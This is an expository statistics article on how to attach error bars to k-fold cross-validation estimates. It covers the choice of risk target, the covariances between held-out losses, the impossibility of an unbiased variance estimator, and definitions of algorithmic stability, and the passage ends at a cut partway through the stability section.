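# Uncertainty of Cross-Validated Test Error and the Role of Algorithmic Stability

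## What k-fold cross-validation estimates

Cross-validation estimates how well a prediction procedure will do on data it has not seen. The analyst divides a data set into parts, fits a model on all the parts but one, measures its errors on the part left out, repeats this until every part has been left out once, and averages the errors. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, traces the idea to a 1931 study of regression and the general method to papers by Stone and Geisser in the mid-1970s. The method needs only a fitting procedure and a way of scoring predictions, so it is used in nearly every area of statistics and machine learning.

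Practitioners usually report the average test error across folds with an error bar, which is often too short. This is partly because the average can be used to estimate several different quantities, and an error bar that is right for one can be wrong for another.

### Risk, and the hold-out estimate

Suppose the data are n independent observations from the same population, each consisting of, say, a patient's measurements and diagnosis. A learner is any procedure that turns such a data set into a model, which is a rule for predicting the diagnosis from the measurements. Least-squares regression and random forests, which average many decision trees, are both learners. A loss function scores a single prediction. The usual choice is squared error for numbers and 0–1 loss for classes, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk of a model, or its test error, is its expected loss on a new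 observation from the population. Training error, the average loss on the observations used to fit the model, is generally lower because the learner has fitted some of the noise in them.

The simplest way to estimate a model's risk without reusing its training data is to test it on a hold-out set. Suppose an analyst with 1,000 patients fits a classifier on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200, where it makes 30 mistakes. The estimated risk is 15%. The variance of an estimate is its average squared distance from its own mean over repeated samples. Once the model is fixed, the 200 losses are independent of one another, so the variance of their average is the variance of one loss divided by 200. The standard error is the square root of that, calculated with the sample variance of the losses because the true variance is unknown. Here it is about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval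 extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 10% to 20%. Its coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval built this way contains its target. With 200 test cases, coverage should be close to 95%.

With the hold-out method, however, the 200 test patients do not help fit the model, and the other 800 do not make the error estimate more precise. The interval also applies to the model fitted on 800 patients, but most analysts would rather use one fitted on all 1,000. In the journal version of *Cross-Validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2023) advise against refitting on the combined data after a hold-out test, because refitting invalidates the interval. In the earlier preprint (2022), they judged the resulting shortfall too small to be a major worry in practice.

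### The K-fold procedure

K-fold cross-validation gets a test loss out of every observation. The analyst splits the n observations at random into K folds of equal size m = n/K. For each fold in turn, the learner fits a model to the other t = n − m observations, and the analyst computes that model's loss on each of the m observations in the fold. This gives one held-out loss per observation:

e_i = loss on observation i of the model trained without the fold containing i

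The cross-validation estimate is their plain average:

CV = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n) / n

K is usually 5 or 10. When K = n, each fold holds one observation, the training set size t is n − 1, and the procedure becomes leave-one-out cross-validation, which takes n separate fits.

The usual error bar is calculated as in hold-out validation, by dividing the sample variance of the n held-out losses by n and taking the square root. This formula assumes that the losses are independent, but they are not, because each observation is used to test one model and train the other K − 1. Judging how much this matters first requires deciding what the interval should contain.

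### Three targets

K-fold cross-validation fits K models, but the analyst generally deploys another model that the learner fits afterwards to all n observations. The deployed-model risk is the risk of this final model, and the fold-model risk is the average risk of the K models. Both are random because they depend on the sample. The expected risk is the learner's risk averaged over all possible training sets of size t, so it is a fixed number for a given learner and population.

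A small invented example shows how the cross-validation estimate differs from several risks it might be taken to estimate. The population has mean 10 and variance 4, the learner predicts every new value by the average of its training data, and the loss is squared error. A model that predicts a then has risk 4 + (a − 10)². The sample is 13, 11, 10 and 8, split into K = 2 folds, {13, 11} and {10, 8}. The model trained on the second fold predicts 9 and has risk 5, and the model trained on the first predicts 12 and has risk 8, so the average risk of the fold models is 6.5. The model trained on all four values predicts 10.5 and has risk 4.25. The expected risk over random training sets of two values is 4 + 2 = 6, because the average of two draws has variance 2. For training sets of four, it is 5. The held-out losses are 16, 4, 4 and 16, so the cross-validation estimate is 10.

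| Quantity | Value here | Typical gap from the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation estimate | 10 | – |
| Fold-model risk | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Expected risk, training size t = 2 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Expected risk, full size n = 4 | 5 | 6.1 |
| Deployed-model risk | 4.25 | 6.2 |

The last column gives the root-mean-square gap between the estimate and each target over repeated samples of four, calculated exactly for a normal population. Such a small sample exaggerates the gaps, but the pattern of one estimate having a different error for each target is general enough to be useful.

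Bates and colleagues note that the deployed-model risk matters most to someone about to use a specific model, while the average risk over training sets matters to a researcher comparing fitting algorithms. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, agree that both matter in practice, and complain that researchers often propose methods for building intervals without stating which risk the interval is meant to contain. Almost nobody is interested in the fold-model risk for its own sake; researchers study it because it is the easiest target to prove theorems about.

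### The chain from the estimate to the deployed model

Lei arranges these quantities in a chain, and each link has its own source of error. The table follows the same order.

The estimate differs from the fold-model risk (10 versus 6.5 in the example) because of evaluation noise, since the analyst sees each of the K models' losses on only m test cases. The fold-model risk differs from the expected risk at training size t (6.5 versus 6) because these K training sets happened to produce better or worse models than average. Changing the training size from t to n then moves the expected risk from 6 to 5. Finally, the deployed model's risk (4.25) differs from the expected risk at size n because the model was fitted to one particular training set.

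Three of the four links have errors that average to zero over repeated samples, so the mean of the cross-validation estimate equals the expected risk at the reduced training size exactly, for every n and K. The fourth link, the change in training size, biases the estimate whenever the target is the error of a model trained on all n observations. Bias is the difference between an estimate's mean over repeated samples and its target. Models usually improve with more data, so cross-validation typically overestimates the error at full size, according to the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024).

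The size of the bias depends on the problem. For least squares with p features, Gaussian data and noise variance 1, the expected risk at training size s is 1 + p/(s − p − 1). With p = 20, that gives 1.253 at s = 100 and 1.290 at s = 90, so ten-fold cross-validation on 100 observations is too high by about 0.04 on average. Leave-one-out is too high by about 0.003. Both are small next to the random error of the estimate, which is around 0.2 in this setting. Bates and colleagues note that with p fixed, the bias generally shrinks like 1/n and soon becomes negligible. If p grows in proportion to n and K stays fixed, the bias approaches a constant instead. The bias can be larger in sparse regression, where a learner can behave quite differently on slightly fewer data. In their simulation of the lasso (regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero) on 50 observations and 500 features,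 ten-fold cross-validation averaged 2.61, while the full-size expected risk was 2.37. More folds reduce the bias but require more fits.

The random components of the cross-validation estimate's error are harder to rank by size. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues split this error into validation uncertainty, from the finite test sets, and training uncertainty, from the randomness of the training data. They expect validation uncertainty to dominate for stable methods such as linear regression. A method is stable, roughly, if its fitted model changes little when one training observation changes. Lei's monograph is based on the fact that suitable versions of this property control every component of the error.

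### Does the estimate follow the model in hand?

Bates and colleagues proved that, for least-squares linear regression, cross-validation does not tend to give a higher estimate when the sample happens to yield an unusually bad model.

The four-number example already contains the argument, since predicting by the average is least squares with only an intercept. Adding 100 to every number in the sample raises each fold model's prediction by 100, so the held-out losses and the cross-validation estimate stay the same. But the deployed model's prediction also rises by 100, which makes it terrible for the original population. The estimate depends only on how the numbers scatter around their own mean, whereas the deployed model's risk depends only on where that mean lies. In a normal sample the scatter and the mean are independent, a classical result, so the estimate carries no information about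 whether this sample's mean is close to 10.

The general proof works the same way. Adding any linear function of the features to the outcomes shifts the fitted coefficients by a matching amount and leaves the held-out residuals unchanged, so the cross-validation estimate is a function of the residuals of the full least-squares fit. The deployed model's risk is a function of the fitted coefficients. Given the features, these residuals and coefficients are independent, so the estimate and the risk are too. Bates and colleagues conclude that an analyst could estimate the deployed model's risk just as well by running cross-validation on new outcomes drawn for the same features.

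How much accuracy is lost by using cross-validation to estimate the deployed-model risk depends on how much that risk varies from sample to sample. Bates and colleagues show that, for Gaussian features with n and p growing together and n/p tending to a constant above 1, the variance of the deployed-model risk shrinks like 1/n, as fast as the variance of the estimate itself. The mean squared error against the deployed-model risk therefore exceeds the mean squared error against the full-size expected risk by an amount of order 1/n, and this excess does not become relatively smaller as the sample grows. In the more traditional regime, with p fixed, the variance of the deployed-model risk shrinks like 1/n², and cross-validation is not precise enough to distinguish the two targets. In their simulation with n = 100 and p = 20, the estimate's correlation was below 1% with the deployed-model risk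 and 8.5% with the fold-model risk.

The theorem assumes that the linear model is true, the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, the fit is unpenalised least squares, and the loss is squared error. When these assumptions are relaxed, the cross-validation estimate can be correlated with the error of the fitted model. Bates and colleagues found correlations of up to 15% for ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. They also found a small positive correlation for logistic regression, though the estimate was still slightly closer to the average error over training sets than to the error of the fitted model.

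In *Prediction Error Estimation in Random Forests*, Krupkin and Hardin (2023) simulated two balanced classes with 10 or 100 independent predictors, a fifth or a tenth of which carried signal, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. With four-fold cross-validation, the estimate for logistic regression was closer on average to the expected error over training sets than to the error of the fitted model, as the work of Bates and colleagues suggests. But the estimate for the random forest was closer to the error of the fitted forest. The same was true when they estimated the forest's error with hold-out sets or with the observations that each tree's bootstrap sample omits.

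This does not contradict the theorem, which never covered forests. I would not conclude much from the flip, because the gaps between the estimates and either target were always below 0.01 and shrank with n, and Krupkin and Hardin used only uncorrelated predictors. But the distinction could matter for forests. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues argue that the difference between the deployed-model risk and its average is negligible for building intervals when the learner's risk converges faster than 1/√n, and that flexible learners with many features, including random forests, usually don't converge that fast.

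A middle position is that the average over training sets is useful evidence about one model even when it is the wrong target. In *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025) fit a model on one training portion and compute its hold-out estimate. They then compute the same estimate for about 40 other random splits and pull the first one towards the average of the rest, by an amount that depends on how much the models' risks seem to differ. In simulations with 150 observations, the cross-validated average was better than the single hold-out estimate when the test portion was small and worse when it was large. The combined estimate did about as well as the better of the two, or improved on it. Its 95% intervals had between 85% and 95% coverage in the simulations, depending on the outcome type and the split. The method treats the models' risks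 as independent normal draws around a common mean, which can only be approximately true because the training sets overlap. Its target is the model fitted on the training portion, so it does not directly estimate the risk of a model refitted on all the data.

### Why the target decides whether an error bar is right

An error bar describes the gap between an estimate and its target, so it must account for every source of difference between them. For the fold-model risk, the only source is evaluation noise. For the expected risk, the error bar must also account for variation among the fitted models. For the deployed-model risk, it must further account for the change in training size and the chance deviation of that model's risk from its expected value. In the four-number example, the correct standard error is 4.9 for the fold-model risk and 6.0 for the expected risk, so even an accurate estimate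 of one is wrong for the other.

*The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025) uses as its baseline a learner that ignores its training data and always returns the same classifier. If that classifier has risk r, every target equals r, the n held-out losses are independent, and the mean squared error of cross-validation is r(1 − r)/n for any K, the same as for a hold-out set of size n. Real learners differ from this baseline to the extent that their output depends on the training data.

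Theoretical papers also differ in which risk they target. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) summarises two results from 2020. Austern and Zhou proved that the estimate is asymptotically normal around the expected risk, with a variance that includes the variability of the fitted models. Bayle and colleagues used the sample variance of the held-out losses to build an interval that is valid for the fold-model risk. O'Connell and Speiser target the expected risk at the training size, while Nachum and colleagues measure error against the deployed-model risk. Two of these papers can therefore appear to disagree about a variance when they are computing different ones.

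In such results, "valid" means that coverage approaches the stated level as n grows. When the target is itself random, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues call the interval a coverage interval. In the stated share of samples, it should likewise contain the value the target takes in that sample. Such a guarantee usually relies on a consistent variance estimate, one whose ratio to the true variance tends to one. A consistent estimate can be wrong at every n, provided its error shrinks to zero relative to the true variance. For example, Bayle and colleagues' variance estimate is (n − 1)/n times the usual one, which makes no difference in the limit because that factor tends to one.

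Choosing a target is necessary, but the usual error bar can still be too narrow. In the lasso simulation with 50 observations, Bates and colleagues found that intervals meant to miss 10% of the time missed the deployed-model risk 22% of the time and the full-size expected risk 16% of the time. With 100 observations, the figures were 27% and 30%, respectively. Neither target was covered better at both sample sizes, and the intervals were far too narrow for both, largely because their formula treats the n dependent losses as independent.

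## Why held-out losses are correlated and no unbiased variance estimate exists

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, showed how the held-out losses depend on one another and how much of the variance the usual formula can miss. They also proved that no estimator based on these losses is unbiased for every problem. Their target is the expected risk at training size t, so the variance in this section is that of the cross-validation estimate around this fixed number, over repeated samples of n observations.

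### Three values in the covariance matrix

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to be high together, and zero when they are independent. The variance of a sum of n quantities is the sum of the covariances of all n² ordered pairs, including each quantity paired with itself, whose covariance is its variance. The cross-validation estimate is the sum of the n held-out losses divided by n, so its variance is the sum of the entries of the losses' n × n covariance matrix, divided by n².

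Most of those entries are equal. The observations are independent draws from one population, and Bengio and Grandvalet assume that the learner ignores the order of its training data. Swapping two observations within a fold, or swapping two whole folds, then changes nothing about the probabilities involved. Every held-out loss therefore has the same distribution, every pair of losses from the same fold has the same joint distribution, and so does every pair from different folds. This leaves only three distinct values:

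- σ_e², the variance of a single held-out loss
- ω, the covariance of two losses from the same fold
- γ, the covariance of two losses from different folds

Each row of the matrix contains one variance, m − 1 entries equal to ω, and n − m entries equal to γ. Adding up the n identical rows and dividing by n² gives

Var(CV) = [σ_e² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ] / n

If the losses were independent, only the σ_e²/n term would remain. Even very small covariances can matter, because the formula multiplies γ by n − m, which is 90 for ten-fold cross-validation on 100 observations and 900 on 1,000.

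The within-fold covariance ω exists because one model predicts every observation in the fold. Once that model is fixed, its losses on different test observations are independent. But the model varies with the training sample, and an unusually bad one raises all m losses together. The covariance ω equals the variance of a fold model's risk, so it cannot be negative. Losses on an ordinary hold-out set have the same covariance if the analyst is estimating the learner's expected risk rather than the risk of the one model tested.

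The between-fold covariance γ has two causes. Two models from different folds share n − 2m training observations, so they tend to be good or bad together. Each of the two held-out observations also helps train the model that is tested on the other. In two-fold cross-validation, the training sets have no observations in common, so only the second cause remains, but γ is still generally not zero.

O'Connell and Speiser separate the two causes for learners whose loss responds smoothly to each training observation. To first order, the contribution of shared training data to γ is never negative, while the contribution of swapped roles can have either sign. The swapped-role contribution is negative when the observations that are hardest to predict are also the ones that most improve the models they train.

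### A case with numbers

We return to the learner that predicts every outcome by the average of its training set, now with squared-error loss, normal outcomes with variance 1, n = 100 and K = 10, so m = 10 and t = 90. Each held-out loss is the square of a prediction error, which is the outcome minus the training average. If two normal variables have mean zero and covariance c, their squares have covariance 2c², so the three values follow from the covariances of the prediction errors.

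A single prediction error has variance 1 + 1/90, the sum of the outcome's variance and the training average's variance, so σ_e² = 2(1 + 1/90)² ≈ 2.0447.

Two errors in the same fold subtract the same training average, which has variance 1/90. Their covariance is 1/90, so ω = 2/8,100 ≈ 0.00025.

For errors in different folds, the two training averages share 80 observations, each with weight 1/90, which adds 80/8,100 to the covariance of the errors. But each outcome is also part of the average subtracted from the other outcome, which contributes −1/90 twice, or −180/8,100 in total. This outweighs the effect of the shared observations, so the covariance is −100/8,100, or −1/81. Squaring this covariance and doubling it gives γ = 2/6,561 ≈ 0.00030, which is positive.

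| Entries of the matrix | Number | Value | Share of Var(CV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variances (σ_e²) | 100 | 2.0447 | 98.6% |
| Same fold (ω) | 900 | 0.00025 | 0.1% |
| Different folds (γ) | 9,000 | 0.00030 | 1.3% |

The entries sum to about 207.4, so the cross-validation estimate has variance 0.02074 and standard error 0.144. Its mean is 1.011, the expected risk at training size 90.

### The exact bias of the naive estimates

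Analysts also estimate the variance by dividing the sample variance of the K fold averages by K. This estimate and the naive one from the n individual losses are biased because of the same property of sample variances.

A sample variance is half the average squared difference between two members of the sample. If two losses have the same mean, the same variance σ_e² and covariance c, half their expected squared difference is σ_e² − c. So the sample variance of the losses estimates σ_e² minus the average covariance between two distinct losses, which is

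c̄ = [(m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ] / (n − 1)

The expected naive estimate is therefore (σ_e² − c̄)/n, while the true variance is [σ_e² + (n − 1)c̄]/n. Subtracting the second from the first gives the bias:

bias from individual losses = −[(m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ] / (n − 1)

The covariance makes the naive estimate wrong in two ways. The formula leaves out the n − 1 covariances in each row of the covariance matrix. It also underestimates σ_e², because variation shared by all the losses cancels when one loss is subtracted from another but remains in their average.

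The same argument works for fold averages. Each has variance v = [σ_e² + (m − 1)ω]/m, and any two have covariance γ. The naive estimate then has expectation (v − γ)/K, against a true variance of [v + (K − 1)γ]/K, so

bias from fold averages = −γ

Yousef (2019), in *Estimating the Standard Error of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators of Classification Rules Performance*, derives this second bias for error rates. An appendix to *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) shows equivalently that the sample variance of the fold scores estimates their variance minus their covariance. The estimate from fold averages includes the within-fold covariance ω, so only γ remains in the bias. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single observation, so the two estimates are identical.

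In the training-average example, the true variance is 0.02074. The variance estimates from individual losses and from fold averages both have expectation 0.02044 after rounding, and are too small by 1.4% and 1.5% respectively. The standard error is therefore only about 0.7% too small, a difference too small to notice in practice.

The covariance γ can be negative, because each observation is used for testing in one fold and for training in the others. Most analysts expect the naive estimate to be too small for the reason Yousef gives, that models trained on largely the same data should behave alike and so γ should be positive, but this argument considers only the shared training data. Suppose the population consists of fair coin tosses labelled 0 and 1, the learner predicts whatever label it was trained on, and the loss counts only missed 1s. With n = 2 and K = 2, a loss of 1 requires the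 test label to be 1 and the training label to be 0, so the two losses can't both be 1. Each loss equals 1 with probability 1/4, so γ = 0 − 1/16 = −1/16. The cross-validation estimate is 1/2 when the labels differ and 0 when they match, so its variance is 1/16. The naive estimate of that variance is 1/4 when the labels differ and 0 when they match, so it averages 1/8, twice the true variance.

The sign is negative here, which O'Connell and Speiser's split allows. The learner can miss only observations labelled 1, and training on one of them produces a model with no misses.

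ω and γ are only weakly bounded. Bengio and Grandvalet show that ω lies between 0 and σ_e², and γ between −[σ_e² + (m − 1)ω]/(n − m) and [σ_e² + (m − 1)ω]/m. The lower limit on γ holds because the variance of the cross-validation estimate can't be negative. The upper limit allows γ to reach σ_e², in which case all the losses are equal and the naive estimate is zero. These limits don't guarantee that the bias is small, so it has to be determined for each learner and population.

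### How large the missing part can be

Bengio and Grandvalet measured the three contributions to the variance in simulations. They mainly used least-squares regression with 30 independent normal inputs that had equal coefficients and together explained about three quarters of the response's variance. They ran ten-fold cross-validation with training sets of 60 to 600 observations. In small samples the contribution of γ was very large. With more data the total variance fell considerably and came mainly from σ_e², because the algorithm returned nearly the same coefficients for every training set.

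They then repeated the experiment with outliers. Each observation had a 5% chance of having its inputs and noise drawn with ten times the usual standard deviation. The contributions of γ and σ_e² were now of the same order, and remained so even with 20 training observations per coefficient. This is probably because least squares gives great weight to extreme inputs, and each outlier is in nine of the ten training sets, so it shifts nine of the fitted models at once.

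They also varied the number of folds from 2 to 120 on a sample of 120. If σ_e², ω and γ were fixed, the formula for Var(CV) would be smallest at an extreme K, since a larger K replaces within-fold pairs with between-fold pairs. But all three change with K, because K affects the training size and the overlap between training sets. In the simulations, the total variance and its three parts changed smoothly with K. Nachum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion theoretically, and find that the best K depends on the learner. For a classifier that always predicts the most common label in its training data, the covariance between folds is the dominant part of the error, and fewer folds are better.

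The shortfall is much larger in the regression with outliers than in the training-average example, and large enough to affect interval coverage. If the estimate is roughly normal, a nominal 95% interval computed with half the true variance covers its target about 83% of the time, and one computed with 70% of the true variance covers it about 90% of the time.

The training average and the regression with outliers are therefore very different cases, and an analyst cannot tell from the naive formula which one applies. The obvious remedy is to estimate ω and γ from the losses and add them back.

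### Why no correction is unbiased

The theorem shows that no function of the held-out losses from one run of K-fold cross-validation is an unbiased estimator of Var(CV) for every distribution.

The proof uses the expected products of pairs of losses. Write μ for the expected loss. The expected value of e_i e_j is σ_e² + μ² when i = j, ω + μ² when the two losses are from the same fold, and γ + μ² when they are from different folds. Now consider any estimate that is a weighted sum of these products. Let a be the total weight on squares, b the total weight on same-fold products, and c the total weight on products from different folds. Its expectation is

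a(σ_e² + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²)

For the estimate to be unbiased, this must equal [σ_e² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ]/n whatever the values of μ, σ_e², ω and γ. Matching the coefficients gives four equations:

- a = 1/n, from σ_e²
- b = (m − 1)/n, from ω
- c = (n − m)/n, from γ
- a + b + c = 0, from μ², which does not appear in the variance

The first three equations make a + b + c equal to 1, so the fourth cannot hold.

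For estimates that aren't weighted sums of products, Bengio and Grandvalet assume a Taylor expansion in the losses, so that the estimate is a constant plus linear, quadratic, cubic and higher terms. The expectations of all the non-quadratic terms involve quantities that Var(CV) does not contain, such as μ alone or third moments, so these terms can't help match the variance for every distribution.

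The variance of the cross-validation estimate is Var(CV) = E[CV²] − μ², where μ is the expected loss. The square of the observed estimate is an unbiased estimate of E[CV²], so an unbiased estimate of the variance exists only if the losses also provide an unbiased estimate of μ². If the losses were independent, the product of any two would have expectation μ². In cross-validation, that expectation also includes a covariance, ω for losses in the same fold or γ for losses in different folds, and one run gives no way to separate it from μ².

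*A parity example.* For leave-one-out cross-validation, a short proof avoids the Taylor expansion. Suppose labels are 0 or 1 and the learner predicts 1 if its training set contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Its prediction for a left-out observation is wrong exactly when the whole sample contains an odd number of 1s. This condition is the same for every observation, so the n held-out losses are either all 0 or all 1.

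Let n be odd, and suppose that some function V of the losses is an unbiased estimate of the variance. If every label in the population is 0, the losses are always 0 and the variance is zero, so V must equal 0 when all the losses are 0. If every label is 1, the number of 1s is odd, so the losses are always 1. The variance is again zero, so V must also equal 0 when all the losses are 1. If the labels are fair coin tosses, the cross-validation estimate is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so its variance is 1/4. But V is 0 in both cases, so its expectation is 0 and it cannot be unbiased.

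With coin-toss labels, the learner's true risk is 1/2, but its held-out losses are either all 0 or all 1. The cross-validation estimate is therefore always off by 1/2, and the naive standard error is always zero. The learner is artificial, but it shows the problem clearly, because its losses look exactly like those of a learner that is always right or always wrong.

### One observation of the direction that matters

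Bengio and Grandvalet also explain the theorem through the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The n losses can be rewritten as n uncorrelated combinations, each scaled to unit length, and the eigenvalues are the variances of these combinations. Because the matrix has only three distinct entries, it has only three distinct eigenvalues.

| Combinations of losses | Number | Eigenvalue | Training-average example |
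|---|---|---|---|
| Differences within folds | n − K | λ₁ = σ_e² − ω | 2.0444 |
| Differences between fold averages | K − 1 | λ₂ = σ_e² + (m − 1)ω − mγ | 2.0439 |
| The overall average | 1 | λ₃ = σ_e² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ | 2.0743 |

The variance of the cross-validation estimate is λ₃/n. The first two eigenvalues are easy to estimate because differences between losses have a known mean of zero, and one run supplies several of them (in the example, 90 within folds and 9 between folds). But a run gives only one value of the overall average, which is the cross-validation estimate itself, and one observation is not enough to estimate its variance when its mean μ is unknown.

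The naive variance formula based on fold averages has expectation λ₂/n, and the one based on individual losses has expectation equal to a weighted average of λ₁ and λ₂, divided by n. The variance of the cross-validated error is λ₃/n, so both formulas are generally biased, though they are accurate when the three eigenvalues are close. According to Bengio and Grandvalet, assuming that the losses are jointly normal does not help, because the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is then undefined for the same reason.

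*The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) states the same impossibility for any variables with a common mean, a common variance σ² and the same covariance C between every pair, whether or not they come from cross-validation. The sample variance of these variables estimates σ² − C, and there is no unbiased estimate of σ², of C or of the variance of their average. Leave-one-out losses fit this description because no two share a fold.

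### What the theorem covers

The theorem rules out estimates that are computed only from the held-out losses of one run and are unbiased for every distribution. Relaxing either condition can make an unbiased estimate possible.

Knowing more about the problem can make an unbiased variance estimate possible. A learner that ignores its training data has ω = γ = 0, so the naive estimate is unbiased for it. In the training-average example with normal outcomes, all three entries of the matrix are proportional to the square of the outcome variance. The ratio between the true variance and the naive estimate's expectation is therefore constant, and multiplying the naive estimate from individual losses by 1.0147 would make it unbiased. This correction requires knowing the learner and the shape of the population, and it would be far too small for the regression with outliers.

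Losses from other model fits may also be enough for an unbiased variance estimate. Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013), in *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators*, give one for the error estimate that averages over all possible splits into a training set of size t and a test set. Their estimate requires n to be at least 2t + 2. The condition arises because estimating μ² takes two independent held-out losses, whose product has expectation μ². Those losses require two separate training sets and two separate test observations, or 2t + 2 observations in total.

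K-fold cross-validation never meets this condition, because it trains on at least half the sample. For ten-fold cross-validation on 100 observations, the training size t is 90, and two independent losses would take 182 observations. Fuchs and Krautenbacher (2014), in *A variance decomposition and a Central Limit Theorem for empirical losses*, say that the variance of the all-splits estimate has no unbiased estimate unless the training set is smaller than half the sample. This relies on an assumption they find intuitive but can't prove, that an unbiased estimate needs at least as many observations as two independent losses do. Krautenbacher (2014), in *Efficient Computation of Unconditional Error Rate Estimators for Learning Algorithms*, derives an unbiased variance estimate for K-fold cross-validation that requires adding new observations to the original sample.

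Bengio and Grandvalet show that the theorem also holds when the e_i are differences between the losses of two learners on the same folds. An analyst comparing two algorithms therefore faces the same problem as one evaluating a single algorithm.

### Repeated splits and independent data

Many analysts repeat K-fold cross-validation with different random splits and use the spread of the results as an error bar. Bengio and Grandvalet reject this because the repetitions are not independent. Every repetition uses the same n observations, so the spread does not measure how the estimate would change with a new sample.

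The training-average example shows how little the spread captures. Some algebra reduces its cross-validation estimate to

CV = [S + 0.235 × B] / n

where S is the sum of squared deviations of the 100 outcomes from their overall average, and B is the part of S that lies between the fold averages. S is the same for every split, and a new split changes only B. The variance between splits of the same sample is about 0.00009 on average, whereas the full variance is 0.0207. The standard deviation across repetitions is thus about 0.0095, while the true standard error is 0.144, fifteen times larger. Dividing the spread by the square root of the number of repetitions would produce an even smaller error bar, and one that would approach zero as the computer ran longer.

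O'Connell and Speiser show that this holds generally under their conditions. The spread between repetitions estimates the noise from assigning observations to folds, and for K-fold cross-validation that noise becomes negligible relative to the total variance as n grows. Repeating the splits reduces this noise, but in the example, repeating them could lower the estimate's variance by at most 0.4%.

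With K independent training sets and K independent test sets, the K average test losses are independent, so γ is zero and the sample variance of the K averages, divided by K, is an unbiased estimate of the variance of their mean. In the proof of the theorem, the third equation disappears because there is no γ to match. The weight c can then be −m/n, where n is now the total number of test observations, and all the remaining equations hold.

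Bengio and Grandvalet checked this in the same regression setting, using ten independent training sets and ten independent test sets of 100 to 600 examples each and repeating the experiment 100,000 times. The naive variance estimate from individual test losses was much too small even in large samples because it omitted ω, the covariance of losses from the same model. The estimate from the ten test-set averages was accurate. Overlap between training sets, which textbooks commonly warn about, is therefore only part of the problem, since the individual-loss formula failed here without any overlap.

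The same logic also applies to whole runs of cross-validation. The appendix to *Crossing the Validation Crisis* shows that when cross-validation is run separately on several independent study sets, the sample variance of the estimates is an unbiased estimate of the variance of one run. This is useful in simulations and in benchmarks with a very large pool of data. It is less useful to an analyst with 100 patients, who would have to split them into several small studies and could then estimate only the variance of cross-validation at that smaller sample size. Fuchs and colleagues make a similar objection to testing with only independent losses, since a sample of n provides at most n/(t + 1) of them and the test would have very little power.

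### Biased estimates that are still good enough

Confidence intervals do not need a variance estimate that is unbiased at every sample size. In the training-average example, the bias of the naive estimate is 1.4%, far smaller than its sampling error. The squared errors of normal outcomes have such long tails that the sample variance of 100 of them typically differs from its expectation by about 37%. Removing the bias would therefore barely improve the interval. In Yousef's simulations with classifiers, the naive estimates even outperformed the alternative he had derived to replace them.

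The bias also shrinks with more data. With n = 1,000 and K = 10, the same formulas give σ_e² ≈ 2.0044, ω ≈ 0.0000025 and γ ≈ 0.0000030, and the naive estimate is only 0.15% too small. The estimate is biased at every n but still consistent, which the theorem does not rule out.

*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020), by Bayle and colleagues, gives a proof of this kind for a different target. Their estimate averages the sample variances within the folds, so it measures only the within-fold differences in the table above. They show that it is still consistent for the variance around the fold-model risk if the learner's loss is stable enough.

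For the expected risk, the naive estimate is consistent when (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ becomes negligible next to σ_e². Since γ is multiplied by nearly n, the covariance between two losses has to shrink faster than 1/n, not just go to zero. For the training average it shrinks like 1/n², which is why the bias fell about tenfold when the sample grew tenfold. For the parity learner γ stays at 1/4 however large the sample, because changing a single training label always reverses the prediction.

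## What algorithmic stability means and which learners have it

Algorithmic stability describes how sensitive a learner is to a single training observation. Replacing one of 90 training values moves the training average by only a ninetieth of the difference between the old and new values, whereas changing one label reverses every prediction of the parity learner. Kutin and Niyogi examined at least ten measures of stability in a 2002 paper, according to *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimate for stable predictors* (Cornec, 2018). The measures differ in how the training set is changed, how the resulting changes are averaged, and whether a change in the model's overall risk counts. A learner can be perfectly stable by one measure and very unstable by another.

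Some notation keeps them apart. Let D be a training set of t independent observations and z a new observation from the same population. Write ℓ(z; D) for the loss on z of the model trained on D, and R(D) for that model's risk, which is the average of ℓ(z; D) over all possible z. D⁻ⁱ is D without observation i, and Dⁱ is D with observation i swapped for a fresh draw. The two changes in loss are

Δ⁻ = ℓ(z; D) − ℓ(z; D⁻ⁱ)

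Δ = ℓ(z; D) − ℓ(z; Dⁱ)

E is the average over the training set, the fresh draw and the new observation. If the learner uses random numbers, such as random starting weights, both fits use the same ones.

### Removing an observation or replacing it

The L_q norm of a random quantity X is (E∣X∣^q)^(1/q). For q = 1 it is the average absolute value, for q = 2 it is the root mean square, and as q grows it approaches the largest absolute value X can take. Lei defines leave-one-out stability as the L_q norm of Δ⁻, which measures the typical change in loss when one observation is removed from the training set. Replace-one stability is the L_q norm of Δ, which measures the typical change when a fresh observation replaces an old one.

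Replace-one stability is at most twice leave-one-out stability. Removing observation i from either D or Dⁱ gives D⁻ⁱ, so by the triangle inequality the effect of replacing an observation is at most the sum of the effects of two removals.

Replace-one stability does not imply leave-one-out stability. Lei's counterexample is a function that equals the sample average when the sample size n is even and the average plus 1 when n is odd. Replacing an observation keeps n the same, so the function changes only by order 1/n. Removing an observation switches n between even and odd, so the function jumps by about 1 however large the sample is. If a learner predicted with this function, leave-one-out cross-validation on 100 observations would test models trained on 99, whose predictions are about 1 higher than those of the deployed model trained on all 100. So replace-one stability, unlike leave-one-out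 stability, cannot control the bias from the change in training size.

### Averaging the change

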